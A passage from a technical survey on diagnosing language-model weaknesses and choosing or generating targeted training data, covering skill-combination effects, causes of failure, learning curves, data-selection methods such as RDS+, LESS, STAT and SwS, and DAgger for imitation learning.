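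Removing the weakness profile from KITE had a larger effect. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average fell from 45.2 to 43.2, slightly below its score of 43.5 before any training. Luo and colleagues did not repeat the diagnosis after using KITE, so it is unclear whether its gains came from improving the skills it targeted.

### Weaknesses that appear in combination

DINA assumes that a learner who has two skills can also use them together. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, give reasons to doubt this. They had two language models separately label 9,304 problems from three mathematics benchmarks with the operations that each solution needs, and people settled the disagreements. The table shows how one model did, before further training, on problems that needed exactly the listed operations.

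| Operations needed | Problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 388 | 74.5% |
| Arithmetic and several linked steps | 1,045 | 68.9% |
| Arithmetic and setting up an equation | 638 | 60.2% |
| Arithmetic, an equation and linked steps | 342 | 49.4% |
| Arithmetic, an equation, applying a concept and rearranging symbols | 237 | 55.7% |
| All five of these operations | 368 | 27.5% |

Adding linked steps lowers the score by about 6 points on plain arithmetic, but by 28 points on problems that already need the other four operations. A profile with a single score for each operation would not show this difference.

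Li and colleagues measure such effects by comparing a set of three operations with the pairs inside it. They start from the accuracy on all problems that include one operation, the anchor, whatever else those problems need. For each added operation they calculate the relative change r in accuracy, and then

combination effect = r(both added) − [r(first added) + r(second added)]

A negative result means that the two additions together lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. For arithmetic, the starting accuracy is 49.1%. It is 17.5% lower, in relative terms, on problems that also need linked steps, and 22.8% lower on those that also need rearranging symbols. The two drops add up to 40.4%, allowing for rounding, which would leave an accuracy of 29.3%. Accuracy on problems that need all three is 25.4%, a drop of 48.4%, so the combination effect is −8.0.

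Most of the effects around arithmetic were about this size or smaller. Effects were larger for problems that combined counting, setting up an equation and comparing quantities, where the effect was −42.7 with counting as the anchor. But only 392 of the 9,304 problems need comparison, and Li and colleagues later chose training data using a ranking that includes sets of three operations with as few as 30 problems. With 30 problems and a true accuracy of 20%, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 7 points from chance, or about 22 on this scale.

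Other kinds of difficulty could also explain part of the pattern. Competition problems tend to need more operations than schoolbook ones, but they are also harder in other ways, such as relying on less familiar ideas. To show that combining operations is itself the obstacle, researchers would have to test the model on each step of the same problems separately and find that it can do them all.

To turn these results into a ranked list of weaknesses, Li and colleagues score each operation, pair and set of three by

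log(1 + n) · √(n/(n + 50)) · (excess errors + pair effect + combination effect)

where n is the number of problems, and an effect counts only if it makes the model worse. The factor in front keeps small samples from dominating the list. At equal weakness, a combination with 3,000 problems scores almost four times as high as one with 30. (In the formula as printed, the excess errors are a fraction and the two effects are percentages, so the excess errors would hardly count unless the researchers converted them.)

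They then trained the model on generated exercises that needed the highest-scoring combinations. Before this training, with 128 attempts at each problem, the model solved 2 of the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, and none from 2026. Afterwards it solved 8 from each year. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing those combinations.

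## Working out the cause and whether more data would help

A weakness profile lists what a model does badly, but not why. The model may have seen too few examples, but a low score can also come from a wrong answer key or a question that nobody could answer. Reading some of the failures is often the quickest way to find out.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports a check of this kind. The researchers trained a language model to write short descriptions of what parts of its own internal activity respond to, and an automatic judge scored them against reference descriptions. People reviewed 100 descriptions that had scored zero and attributed only 27% to ordinary mistakes by the model. In 43.5% of cases the reference was poor, and in 11% the judge was wrong. The other 18% involved activity so rare that the model had too few examples. Retraining the model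 would therefore have been the wrong response to more than half of the zeros.

### Six causes and their signs

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | The error falls steadily as the model trains on more of them | Collect more |
| Wrong training labels | The model is confidently wrong, and similar training examples carry the same wrong label | Correct the labels |
| Unfair test | Much weaker models score higher, or experts prefer the answers that lost | Change the answer key, judge or voting rule |
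| Fault in the data pipeline | Odd text keeps turning up in the output, and the training data contain it too | Fix the processing stage and retrain |
| Question that the input doesn't answer | Experts can't answer it either, or give several good answers | Remove or reword it |
| Model too small | The model fails even on examples it has trained on many times | Use a larger model |

Rarity in the training data is an easy first clue that a failure comes from too few examples. *FailureAtlas* (2025), the layer-by-layer search for prompts that an image generator gets wrong, compares how often a failed combination appears in the generator's training set with the average for combinations of the same length. If the frequency is below a chosen fraction of that average, the method attributes the failure to scarcity. The paper presents this only as a hint, because adding pictures may not fix the failure.

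Wrong labels are harder to spot because a large model can memorise them. Its loss on those examples is then low, so searching the training set for high loss or low confidence misses them. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) uses the gradient, the change that one more training step on an example would make to the model. Memorising a label shrinks the gradient but doesn't change its pattern. The method compares the pattern for the given label with the pattern for the closest alternative label. Even after a model had fitted at least 99% of its wrong labels, this comparison ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a right one 94% to 96% of the time. The developer gets a list of proposed corrections and an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

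Better training data can sometimes close the gap between a smaller model and a larger one, as AuditDM's examples did on science diagrams, so a model that fails where a larger one succeeds isn't necessarily too small.

### A test that rewards the wrong answers

Zeng and colleagues ranked 64 models at each node of a capability tree for Chatbot Arena and found that GPT-4 ranked low on requests about ethical and inclusive communication. Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, two small open models from 2023, ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 at that node. Such a reversal is a reason to suspect a flaw in the test before a weakness in the models.

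The researchers ran a moderation tool, which flags toxic text, on the requests and the answers. It flagged 19.5% of the requests at this node, compared with 4.72% in the whole benchmark. When one answer was toxic and the other was not, voters preferred the toxic answer 86.84% of the time at this node and 50.89% of the time overall.

The first of those percentages matches 33 votes out of 38, so the sample may have been small. The tool also flagged only about a fifth of the node's requests, although it probably missed some toxic ones. Ranking the models again without the toxic requests would show how much of GPT-4's low position they explain. The remedy is to score such requests differently, for instance by counting a refusal as a good answer.

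### Tracing bad output to its source

*No Second Run* found three strange patterns in the output of its pilot models and traced each one to a different fault.

| Output | Source | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Something resembling a secret access key, then the same block of settings over and over | Configuration files in the code data | Remove such content at the cleaning stage |
| A quiz question, "Does this sentence make sense?", in reply to a request for dinner ideas | Synthetic questions in an open-source collection | Filter synthetic data more strictly |
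| An endless series of nearly identical division problems | A prompt that produced synthetic data with too little variety | Rewrite the prompt |

AI agents wrote a detector for each pattern and ran it on all 1,053 subsets of the training data. People decided which of the matching subsets to investigate first. The agents then inspected the data after each processing stage until they found the stage that introduced the fault, and proposed a fix for people to approve.

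The model's average score on 22 benchmarks was 47.78 in the first pilot and 56.83 at the same point in training in the main run. The team also changed the data mix and the training settings between the runs, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from these repairs.

### Predicting what more data would buy

If none of the other causes fits, the developer still has to find out whether more data would help enough to be worth the cost. A *learning curve* plots a model's error against the number of training examples. To draw one, the developer trains copies of the model on, say, 10%, 20% and 50% of the existing data, tests each copy, and extends the curve to estimate the error with more data than has been collected.

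A curve of a model's error against the number of training examples usually has three parts. With very few examples, the model is close to guessing. Then the error falls along a power law, b·n^(−a), where n is the number of examples. If a is 0.5, four times as much data halves the error. Finally, the curve levels off.

*No Second Run* fits a simpler curve, in which the score rises by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in data. A model that scores 40 at the first measurement and gains 10 points per tenfold increase would need 100 times as much data to reach 60. This curve has no ceiling, so it can't show where improvement will stop.

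A failure region needs a curve of its own, and data from outside the region may help it too. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed this formula for the error on a group g:

error ≈ σ²/n_g^p + τ²/n^q + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total across all groups. The first term is the part of the error that only the group's own examples can reduce, and the second is the part that any example can reduce. The exponents p and q set how fast each part shrinks. The last term, δ, is the irreducible error, which remains however much data the developer collects.

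Suppose two equally common regions have 100 examples each, and each region's error depends only on its own data. The error is 0.05 + 2/√n in region A and 0.30 + 0.5/√n in region B, where n is now the number of examples from that region. The developer can add 300 more examples.

| Where the 300 examples go | Error in A | Error in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 25% | 35% | 30% |
| All to B | 25% | 32.5% | 28.8% |
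| Half to each | 17.6% | 33.2% | 25.4% |
| All to A | 15% | 35% | 25% |

B is the weaker region, but it is the worse place to add training data because its error is already at 35% and more data can't bring it below 30%. A floor that high is a reason to reconsider the other possible causes. For instance, wrong answers in the test key would keep B's measured error high no matter how much the model learned.

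Rolf and colleagues also worked out the split that gives the lowest average error when p is the same for every group. Each group's share of the training set should be proportional to

(γσ²)^(1/(p+1))

where γ is the group's share of the population. The irreducible error doesn't appear in this expression at all. For A and B it gives A 72% of the 500 examples, or 258 of the 300 new ones, and an average error of 24.9%. The expression also favours small groups. If p is 0.5 and two groups differ only in size, one that makes up 10% of the population should get about 19% of the data.

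The developer has to estimate these curves, and the estimates can be very unstable. Rolf and colleagues fitted them separately to ten pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews, half about history books and half about fantasy, and used each fit to choose the mix for a new training set. The recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82% for a new set of 40,000 reviews, and from 0.02% to 4% for a set of 5,000. Even so, the recommended mixes led, on average, to lower error on the worse-off genre than equal shares or shares that matched the population.

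The formula also assumes that extra data never hurts. Rolf and colleagues found an exception in a collection of skin photographs, where 7,401 of the 16,965 training images came from a single study that contained only harmless marks. Leaving that study's images out made the model better at recognising cancer in photographs from the other studies.

### Dividing a budget with Slice Tuner

*Slice Tuner* (Tae and Whang, 2020) divides the data into groups, called slices, and uses learning curves to decide how many new examples to buy for each.

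1. It trains the model on random fractions of the data, taking the same percentage from every slice, and measures each slice's loss on held-out examples.
2. It fits a power law to each slice, giving more weight to the larger fractions because their results are less noisy.
3. It finds the split of the budget with the lowest predicted value of

   Σ lossᵢ + λ · Σ max(0, lossᵢ/L − 1)

   where lossᵢ is the predicted loss on slice i after the purchase and L is the current average loss.
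4. It buys part of the data, fits the curves again and repeats until the money runs out.

The second sum, weighted by λ, penalises slices that do worse than average. In the example above, L is 0.30. Giving everything to A scores 0.50 + 0.17λ, and giving everything to B scores 0.575 + 0.08λ. Lower is better, so A is the better choice if λ is below 0.9 and B if it is above. Tae and Whang's default is 1, which would narrowly favour B. Whether to put the data into the weaker region therefore depends on how much the developer cares about the worst-off users compared with the average.

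The fourth step is there because adding data for one slice can change the curves of the others. When Tae and Whang added only pictures of white men to a collection of faces, the loss fell for white women but rose for most other groups. On pictures of ten kinds of clothing, 6,000 new examples lowered the loss from 0.423 to 0.327 when the system planned all the additions at once, and to about 0.30 when it refitted the curves along the way.

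In another test on the clothing pictures, adding 3,000 examples lowered the loss from 0.472 to 0.341 when Slice Tuner divided them among the slices, and to 0.355 when they were split equally. For faces, the gap was smaller (0.547 against 0.554). Slice Tuner also beat an equal split when each slice began with only 30 examples and the curves were very noisy.

Tae and Whang did not compare Slice Tuner with buying data for the slices with the highest loss. In the 6,000-picture test, one version of Slice Tuner gave 71% of the new pictures to the three kinds of clothing that started with the highest losses, so this much simpler rule might have done nearly as well.

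### When a group's own data makes no difference

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues tested the common assumption that a rare or low-scoring group needs more of its own data. They fine-tuned models on chest X-rays, skin photographs and online comments, keeping the total number of examples fixed while raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points.

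The results varied widely. The X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether its fine-tuning data contained only older patients or none. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on photographs from one source when it had trained on none of them. Neither a group's rarity in the earlier training data nor the model's low starting accuracy on that group consistently predicted which groups would benefit.

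A better predictor was how differently the model represents the groups. If its embeddings of older and younger patients with the same diagnosis are similar, it can learn about one group from X-rays of the other, and σ in Rolf and colleagues' formula is close to zero. Alloula and colleagues proved a version of this. Let ε be the distance between the two groups' embeddings, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Changing the mix of groups in the training data can change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus any change in overall accuracy. If ε is 0.01, the 2ε term is 2 percentage points.

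The developer can measure this distance before collecting anything, although the estimate is unreliable for groups with only a few dozen examples. For two large radiology models, the distance correctly predicted that balancing the data by type of image would help more than balancing by gender or race, though the gain was only two or three points. These experiments also swapped one group's data for another's, so they show less about adding data to an existing set.

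### Examples that the model cannot learn

A model fails to learn some examples however often it sees them, and a method that looks for weaknesses will tend to pick those examples. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) describe this problem in *Mind Your Outliers!*, where they tried active learning on visual question answering, the task of answering questions about pictures. They tested eight selection methods with five models and four datasets, and none reliably beat choosing examples at random.

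To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on all the available examples and tracked how much probability it gave to each right answer. For 25% to 30% of the examples in the main dataset, that probability was low and hardly changed during training. They read random samples of such examples from two datasets, and every one belonged to a recognisable group, which they call a *collective outlier*. Some questions required reading text in the picture, such as "What is the first word on the black car?" Others needed outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning. Still others had more than one right answer, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things.

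The model's predictions on these questions were uncertain, so the questions made up much of what uncertainty-based methods selected early on. Random selection picked them only as often as they occurred. Choosing the examples with the highest loss carries the same risk as choosing the most uncertain ones.

When the researchers removed half of the pool, starting with examples whose probability was low and steady, active learning became two to three times as efficient as random selection. Removing a quarter or a tenth helped less. But no more than about 30% of the pool was hard to learn, so at least two-fifths of the examples in the largest cut must have been of other kinds. Some were probably very easy examples, whose probability also hardly changes.

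Their method needs the right answers for the whole pool, so it can't help decide which questions to label. A developer who already has labelled training data can still use it to check a failure region. If the model has trained on many similar examples without improving on them, buying more is unlikely to help. The developer then has to read the examples to choose a fix, because a question with several right answers needs rewording, while a question about text in a picture needs a model that can read. The check also has to be repeated for each new model, since one that can read text may easily learn examples that models from 2021 couldn't.

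## Selecting or writing the training examples

When a diagnosis points to a shortage of examples, the developer has to get more. Suppose a learner has failed 50 questions that need trigonometry to analyse a figure. If the developer already has a large *pool* of training examples, mostly about other things, they can search it for suitable ones. They can also have another model write new examples. Researchers have tried four main ways of getting the examples.

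| Method | Rule for choosing | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve similar examples | Closest match to a failed question | Matches the topic and misses the mistake |
| Rank by influence | Largest estimated drop in loss on the failed questions | A lower loss may not bring more right answers |
| Reweight by missing skill | More examples of a skill the more often the learner lacked it | Wrong skill labels |
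| Generate new examples | A prompt names the weakness, and filters remove bad results | Wrong answers and repetitive questions |

### Retrieving examples that resemble the failures

For retrieval, the developer uses the failed questions, with their right answers, as *queries* and looks for the training examples most like them. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, measure likeness with the learner's own internal activity. Their method, RDS+, runs the learner over an example, takes the list of numbers that its last layer produces for each word, and averages these lists, giving later words more weight. If v is the resulting list for a query and d the list for a candidate from the pool, then

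similarity = v·d / (‖v‖ ‖d‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The developer still has to turn these scores into a selection. Suppose there are two queries and four candidates:

| Candidate | Similarity to query 1 | Similarity to query 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.10 |
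| D | 0.15 | 0.60 |

If only two examples can be picked, taking the highest scores overall gives A and B, which do little for query 2. RDS+ instead uses *round-robin* selection, going through the queries in turn and picking the best remaining candidate for each. It picks A for query 1 and D for query 2. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rules on the same scores and found that taking the highest scores consistently did worse.

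Ivison and colleagues selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tests, which ranged from school mathematics to programming and general chat, and trained a separate copy of Llama 2 7B for each. They selected first from a pool of 200,000 examples and then from the full 5.8 million. The table shows averages over the seven tests. "Balanced random" means drawing equally from each dataset in the pool.

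| Selection method | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| Balanced random | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Examples with medium loss | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| Examples with the highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |

RDS+ gained from the larger pool, probably because it contained closer matches. Nearly two-thirds of its lead over random selection in that pool came from two tests, general chat (53.5 against 29.0) and school mathematics (33.9 against 16.5). On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it led by only 2.2 points. Every method except random selection was run only once, but a gap of nine points is too large to be explained by variation between runs.

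The queries matter as much as the search. In a later experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and a newer pool, RDS+ averaged 76.1 with queries resembling the tests, but 67.3 with queries from Arena Hard, a collection of difficult chat requests. Balanced random selection averaged 74.7. A developer who starts from the wrong failures could likewise end up with worse data than a random draw. The queries in these experiments were sampled from each test whether or not the learner had failed them, so the results show that selection can target a task, but are weaker evidence that it can target a weakness within a task.

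### Estimating an example's influence

An example can resemble a failed question without helping the learner to answer it. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, tried to estimate the help directly. Their starting point is the gradient, which gives the direction in which a change to the model's parameters would raise its loss fastest. Training on an example z moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. If the step size is η, the loss on a failed question q changes by about

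−η · g(z)·g(q)

where g(z) and g(q) are the two gradients. Take a model with two parameters, a step size of 0.01 and a failed question whose gradient is (3, 4). A training example with the same gradient lowers the loss on that question by 0.25. One with the gradient (4, −3) leaves it unchanged, and one with (−3, −4) raises it by 0.25.

Real fine-tuning needs some adjustments. An example's gradient is an average over the words of its answer, and short answers tend to have larger gradients, so the plain formula favours them. LESS therefore compares only directions. It also replaces g(z) with the update u(z) that Adam, the usual training algorithm for language models, would actually make. The score is

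influence of z on q = Σᵢ ηᵢ · cos(gᵢ(q), uᵢ(z))

where i runs over four saved versions of the model from a short training run on a random 5% of the pool. To save space, LESS compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers. Computing the gradients for a pool of 270,000 examples took 48 hours on one A100 chip, but after that, choosing data for a new target took less than a minute.

Llama-2-7B scored 2.6 to 3.7 points higher on three tests when trained on the 5% of the pool that LESS selected than when trained on a random 5%. For a Bengali question about a passage of text, word matching picked Bengali examples of unrelated tasks, while LESS picked an English example of answering a question from a passage.

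A lower loss doesn't always mean more right answers, though. Nayak and colleagues sorted a pool of examples into ten bands by distance from the queries and trained a model on 500 examples from each. When they measured distance with LESS, the loss on the queries rose steadily from the nearest band to the farthest. It did not reliably rise when they used RDS+ or an ordinary text-embedding model. Yet on four of the five tests, training on the nearest examples chosen by the embedding model led to higher scores than training on the nearest chosen by LESS.

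They also varied the budget from 500 to 10,000 examples. LESS with round-robin selection was often best at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and random selection often caught up. This makes sense if the closest matches are picked first and later picks are more like the rest of the pool. With a different pool, RDS+ and the embedding model matched or beat LESS.

Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ beat random selection even at hundreds of thousands of examples, but they were selecting from millions, so good matches took longer to run out. When they counted the computation that selection uses, RDS+ was better only from about 326,000 selected examples. For smaller sets, using the same computation to train on more random data worked at least as well. A developer who wants 1,000 examples should therefore expect selection to give better data, but not to save computation.

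### Why hard examples are often poor training data

In an experiment by Ivison and colleagues, the worst method was choosing the examples with the highest loss. It scored more than ten points below random selection from the large pool, even though high loss seems a natural sign of what a model still has to learn. On school mathematics, the model trained on the highest-loss examples scored 6.1, compared with 16.5 for the model trained on random data.

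A high loss means the learner gave the answer a low probability. The answer may be wrong, garbled or oddly formatted. The learner may also be unable to learn the example at all, as with the questions that undermined active learning for Karamcheti and colleagues. Even a sound example can be hard for reasons unrelated to the diagnosed weakness. In the two-parameter example above, training on an example with a gradient of (400, −300) would change the parameters a lot without helping with the failed question. A larger pool makes this worse because it contains more strange examples for the rule to select.

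Two studies from 2024 made many people doubt data selection altogether. One of them, *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale: Random Selection is Almost All You Need* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024), used six methods to pick 10,000 examples from each of two large collections. None did significantly better than five random draws. But the significance test pooled scores from benchmarks on which models trained on random data scored from about 33 to 84, so it could hardly have detected a gain of a few points. The study also gave LESS, one of the six methods, 1,000 randomly drawn examples as its target, so LESS wasn't selecting data to fix any particular weakness.

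In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) tested methods of selecting training data for general instruction-following in more than 60 set-ups, and none consistently beat random selection. On one human-written dataset, a method called Cherry performed best with a budget of 5,000 examples and worst with 10,000. Using Cherry to select from 52,000 examples cost $111, while training on all of them cost about $16. These methods looked for generally "good" examples without first diagnosing the model's weaknesses, and Diddee and Ippolito suggest that selection is more useful when the developer has a specific goal.

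### Targeting the missing skill

Even with a specific goal, choosing examples by their similarity to a failed question can miss the skill the model needs to practice. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that failed a question about an ellipse. It handled the geometry correctly but made a mistake solving the final equation. A search for similar questions returned another ellipse problem, although the model needed practice with equations.

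The STAT method uses a stronger model to identify what went wrong. Its experiments used 1,000 of the 5,000 questions in the MATH test set for diagnosis and the rest for the final test.

1. **Find difficult questions.** The learner answers the 1,000 questions, and a *reward model*, a separate model that judges mathematical reasoning, scores each step of its answers from 0 to 1. A question counts as difficult if the final step or the average scores 0.85 or less, or if any earlier step scores 0.7 or less.
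2. **Label the missing skills.** GPT-4o mini, the teacher, reads each difficult question with the learner's answer. It names the skills that the learner lacked, usually two or three, from a list drawn up for that branch of mathematics.
3. **Build the training set.** For every missing skill on every difficult question, STAT-Sel draws five questions that need that skill from the MATH training set. STAT-Syn instead shows the teacher three such questions and asks for two new ones.

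STAT-Sel therefore makes five draws for a skill for each difficult question on which the learner lacked it. If the learner lacked equation solving on 200 of these questions and modular arithmetic on 20, STAT-Sel makes 1,000 draws for the first skill and 100 for the second.

The first step doesn't need an answer key. In a check on another small model, it flagged 92% of the questions the model had got wrong. Of all the questions it flagged, the model had got 70% wrong. A much simpler rule, which flags a question when no two of five attempts agree, was about as accurate overall. The skill labels are less reliable. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the same answers, it named only 43% of the skills GPT-4o mini had named.

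He et al. compared several training sets of 9,500 question-and-answer pairs. The "ordinary" set contained randomly chosen MATH training questions with answers rewritten by the teacher. For the two similarity sets, they started from the same difficult questions as STAT but used embeddings to find related training questions. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH after fine-tuning and after further training by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems repeatedly and its successful attempts become more likely.

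| Training set | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 45.4 |
| Ordinary | 45.2 | 47.4 |
| Similar questions, selected | 46.0 | 50.4 |
| Similar questions, generated | 48.8 | 49.7 |
| STAT-Sel | 51.5 | 52.2 |
| STAT-Syn | 50.2 | 51.0 |

STAT-Sel gained 7.5 points from questions that were already in the MATH training set, while ordinary training on that set gained 1.2. Of the two generated sets, the one made by telling the teacher which skill was missing gained only 1.4 points more than the one made by showing it similar questions. That difference is small given that each score, with 4,000 test questions, has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

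Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between the two selected sets from 5.5 points to 1.8. For Qwen2.5-3B, using STAT before reinforcement learning made little difference. The model scored 61.6 with reinforcement learning alone, 62.8 with STAT-Sel first and 61.8 with STAT-Syn first. A developer who already plans to use reinforcement learning may therefore gain little from STAT on some models.

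The test favoured STAT in one respect, because the profile came from a split of the MATH test set. The diagnosis therefore used the same kind of question as the final evaluation, and few developers can match their tests to real use so closely. Some of the gain did carry over to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the Llama model's score rose from 73.0 to 80.2 with STAT-Sel and to 77.8 with ordinary data.

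The gains on AIME deserve less weight. The competition has 30 questions a year, so the rise from 33.3% to 43.3% on the 2024 questions after STAT-Sel means three more questions solved. He and colleagues also counted a question as solved if any of 64 attempts was right.

### Writing problems for reinforcement learning

In fine-tuning, a model can copy a good answer to a problem it always gets wrong, but in reinforcement learning it learns only from its own attempts. Under group relative policy optimization, the model learns nothing from a problem if its attempts all fail or all succeed. If it solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts has an 85% chance of containing no success. At a success rate of 50%, the chance that all eight fail or all eight succeed is less than 1%.

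Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, therefore use persistent failures as a guide for writing other problems that the learner can sometimes solve.

1. **Find the failures.** The learner goes through a first round of reinforcement learning, and the system records its accuracy on each problem every time the problem comes up. A problem counts as a weakness if accuracy never reaches 50% and the trend is downward. Accuracies of 3/8, 2/8 and 1/8 qualify, while 1/8, 2/8 and 3/8 do not, because the learner is still improving.
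2. **Extract the concepts.** Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct lists the ideas behind each failed problem, such as "properties of equilateral triangles".
3. **Recombine them.** The system draws a first concept at random, favouring common ones. It then adds concepts from the same branch of mathematics, preferring those that often occur together with the ones already chosen or have similar embeddings.
4. **Write and filter.** The same Llama model writes a problem from each combination. A reasoning model supplies the answer, and several filters remove bad problems.
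5. **Train again.** The learner continues with the original problems and 40,000 new ones.

(Taken literally, the printed rule in the first step leaves out a problem that the learner never solves at all, since a flat line at zero has no downward trend. Liang and colleagues clearly mean to include such problems.)

Each branch gets a share of the new problems equal to its failure rate divided by the sum of all the failure rates. With rates of 30%, 10% and 10%, the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. This rule doesn't account for how much each branch can improve.

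A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 56.7 across eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.7 for a copy that kept training on the original problems for the same number of steps. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the scores were 68.4 and 60.7. These averages include AIME scores from single runs. With the 32-run AIME averages that Liang and colleagues also report, the gain shrinks from 10.0 to 8.3 points for the smaller model and from 7.7 to 4.3 for the larger one.

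The copy in that comparison got no new problems, so any new problems might have helped the learner. In a smaller experiment, Liang and colleagues chose 40,000 problems from an existing collection, either those closest to the learner's failures or a random set. Training on the targeted set produced higher accuracy. But the learner soon solved the random problems on every attempt, after which they too provided no training signal. The targeted problems may therefore have helped partly because they were harder, regardless of their subject.

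Deliberately varying the difficulty did make a difference. Problems that the learner solved in 5 to 7 of 8 attempts gave the fastest early gains, but those gains then stopped. Problems it solved in 1 to 4 of 8 attempts gave slower gains that lasted longest. These problems were also hard, but unlike the high-loss examples that gave such poor results in fine-tuning, they had checked answers and the learner sometimes solved them.

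### Mixing and cleaning the data

Nobody has established what share of the training data should be targeted. New problems made up about 77% of the second-stage training set for the smaller SwS models, while STAT's training sets were entirely targeted. Neither study tried other shares. A developer can train copies of the learner on different shares of targeted data, such as 25%, 50% and 100%, and compare their performance inside and outside the failure region. Including some older material helps prevent forgetting, especially when the cycle runs more than once.

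Targeting weaknesses matters less when they are common, because a random sample already contains many examples of them. *IndustryLLM* (2026) describes a model for industrial purchasing that did badly on 30.1% of a set of generated questions. A random sample of 25,000 such questions would include about 7,500 of these weak ones. Training on 25,000 weak questions instead gave only a small advantage, and the paper doesn't estimate the uncertainty.

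Generated examples need a check on both the question and the answer. Gupta and colleagues' prompts for CRAFT describe the weak capability and its neighbouring capabilities, and include sample questions. Even a good prompt produces many unusable problems. SwS generated a million problems for the 32-billion-parameter model. Language models rated problems for accuracy and solvability, and this quality check alone removed 78% of those that reached it.

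STAT-Syn has the teacher write three solutions to each question and keeps the question only if at least two agree on the answer. SwS requires the most common answer to appear in at least half of the attempts. These checks can filter out wrong answers that vary between attempts, but not a mistake that keeps recurring. Suppose each of a teacher's three solutions independently has a 70% chance of being right. If its wrong answers never match, every answer that passes STAT-Syn's check is correct, but if it always makes the same mistake on a given question, about 22% of the accepted answers are wrong.

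SwS then keeps only problems on which the learner's answers match the supplied answer 25% to 75% of the time. One generated problem was impossible because it made D the midpoint of side BC and also made BD three units longer than DC. The reasoning model had still supplied an answer, 15/2. The learner never reached that answer, so the filter removed the problem.

With this check, a generally weaker teacher improved a stronger student, because the student rarely repeated the teacher's mistakes. But the check also removes valid problems that the student can't yet solve, and these may be the best examples of the weakness. Reading a sample of the rejected problems would show how many are worth keeping for fine-tuning, where the student can train on full solutions.

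Repetition is the other common problem with targeted data. LESS gives two identical examples the same high score, even though the second would help less than the first. A simple remedy is to cluster similar examples and take the best from each cluster. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, this raised the average score of a method that picks high-loss examples from 47.6 to 52.5 on Llama3-8B and from 54.0 to 57.2 on Qwen2-7B. Those scores are close to those of random selection.

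Generated data make the problem worse, since a model tends to write similar things from similar prompts. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) tested selection methods on pools with a growing share of generated text. Methods that score each example separately did very badly on tasks where the model has to write its answer. Methods that score examples as a group, accounting for how they relate to one another, balanced usefulness and variety better. In the pool with the largest share of generated text, one of these methods beat random selection only after the researchers tripled the weight it gave to relations between examples.

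## Adding demonstrations where an acting system fails

When a system acts over many steps, each action helps determine the next *state*, the situation in which it acts next. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem, by contrast, doesn't change the next problem. Suppose a program learns to drive by copying someone who always stays in the middle of the road. If the program drifts towards the edge, it encounters a view that isn't in its training data, because the human driver never drifted. It is then more likely to make another mistake and drift further.

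Such a learner usually trains on *demonstrations*, which pair a state with the action a teacher takes there. Recording more of the teacher's ordinary driving only adds more views from the middle of the road, but the learner needs demonstrations that start near the edge.

### How one mistake leads to others

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how many mistakes this can cause. Let T be the number of steps in a task, and ε the share of states in the teacher's runs where the learner would choose a different action. If the learner has trained only on those runs, its expected number of mistakes when acting alone can be as high as T²ε.

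With T = 100 and ε = 1%, that is 100² × 0.01 = 100, or a mistake at every step. This can happen to a learner that, on the teacher's runs, always gets the first step wrong and the other 99 right, for an average error of 1%. When it acts alone, its first step takes it somewhere the teacher never went, and it may get everything after that wrong. If the errors are instead spread evenly, so that each step has a 1% chance of a first mistake, and the learner never recovers, it makes about 37 mistakes on average.

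For longer tasks, the limit exceeds the number of steps. At T = 200, it is 400 mistakes, but a run can contain at most 200. The formula adds up all the steps that each mistake might spoil, so if a run has two mistakes, it can count the same steps twice.

If ε is the error rate on the states that the learner itself reaches, the limit is much lower, at about uTε, where u is the most mistakes that one wrong action can add to the total if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If a wrong action adds only one mistake, u is 1 and the limit is 100 × 0.01 = 1 mistake. If recovery takes five steps, the limit is 5. If even the teacher couldn't recover, as when a car goes over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the limit is back at 100.

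### Labelling the states the learner visits

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is Ross and colleagues' method for getting a low error rate on the learner's own states.

1. The teacher performs the task, and the learner trains on the recorded states and actions.
2. The learner performs the task. In some versions the teacher controls part of the early runs, so that a poor learner doesn't spend them stuck in one place.
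3. The teacher labels every state in those runs with the action it would have taken there.
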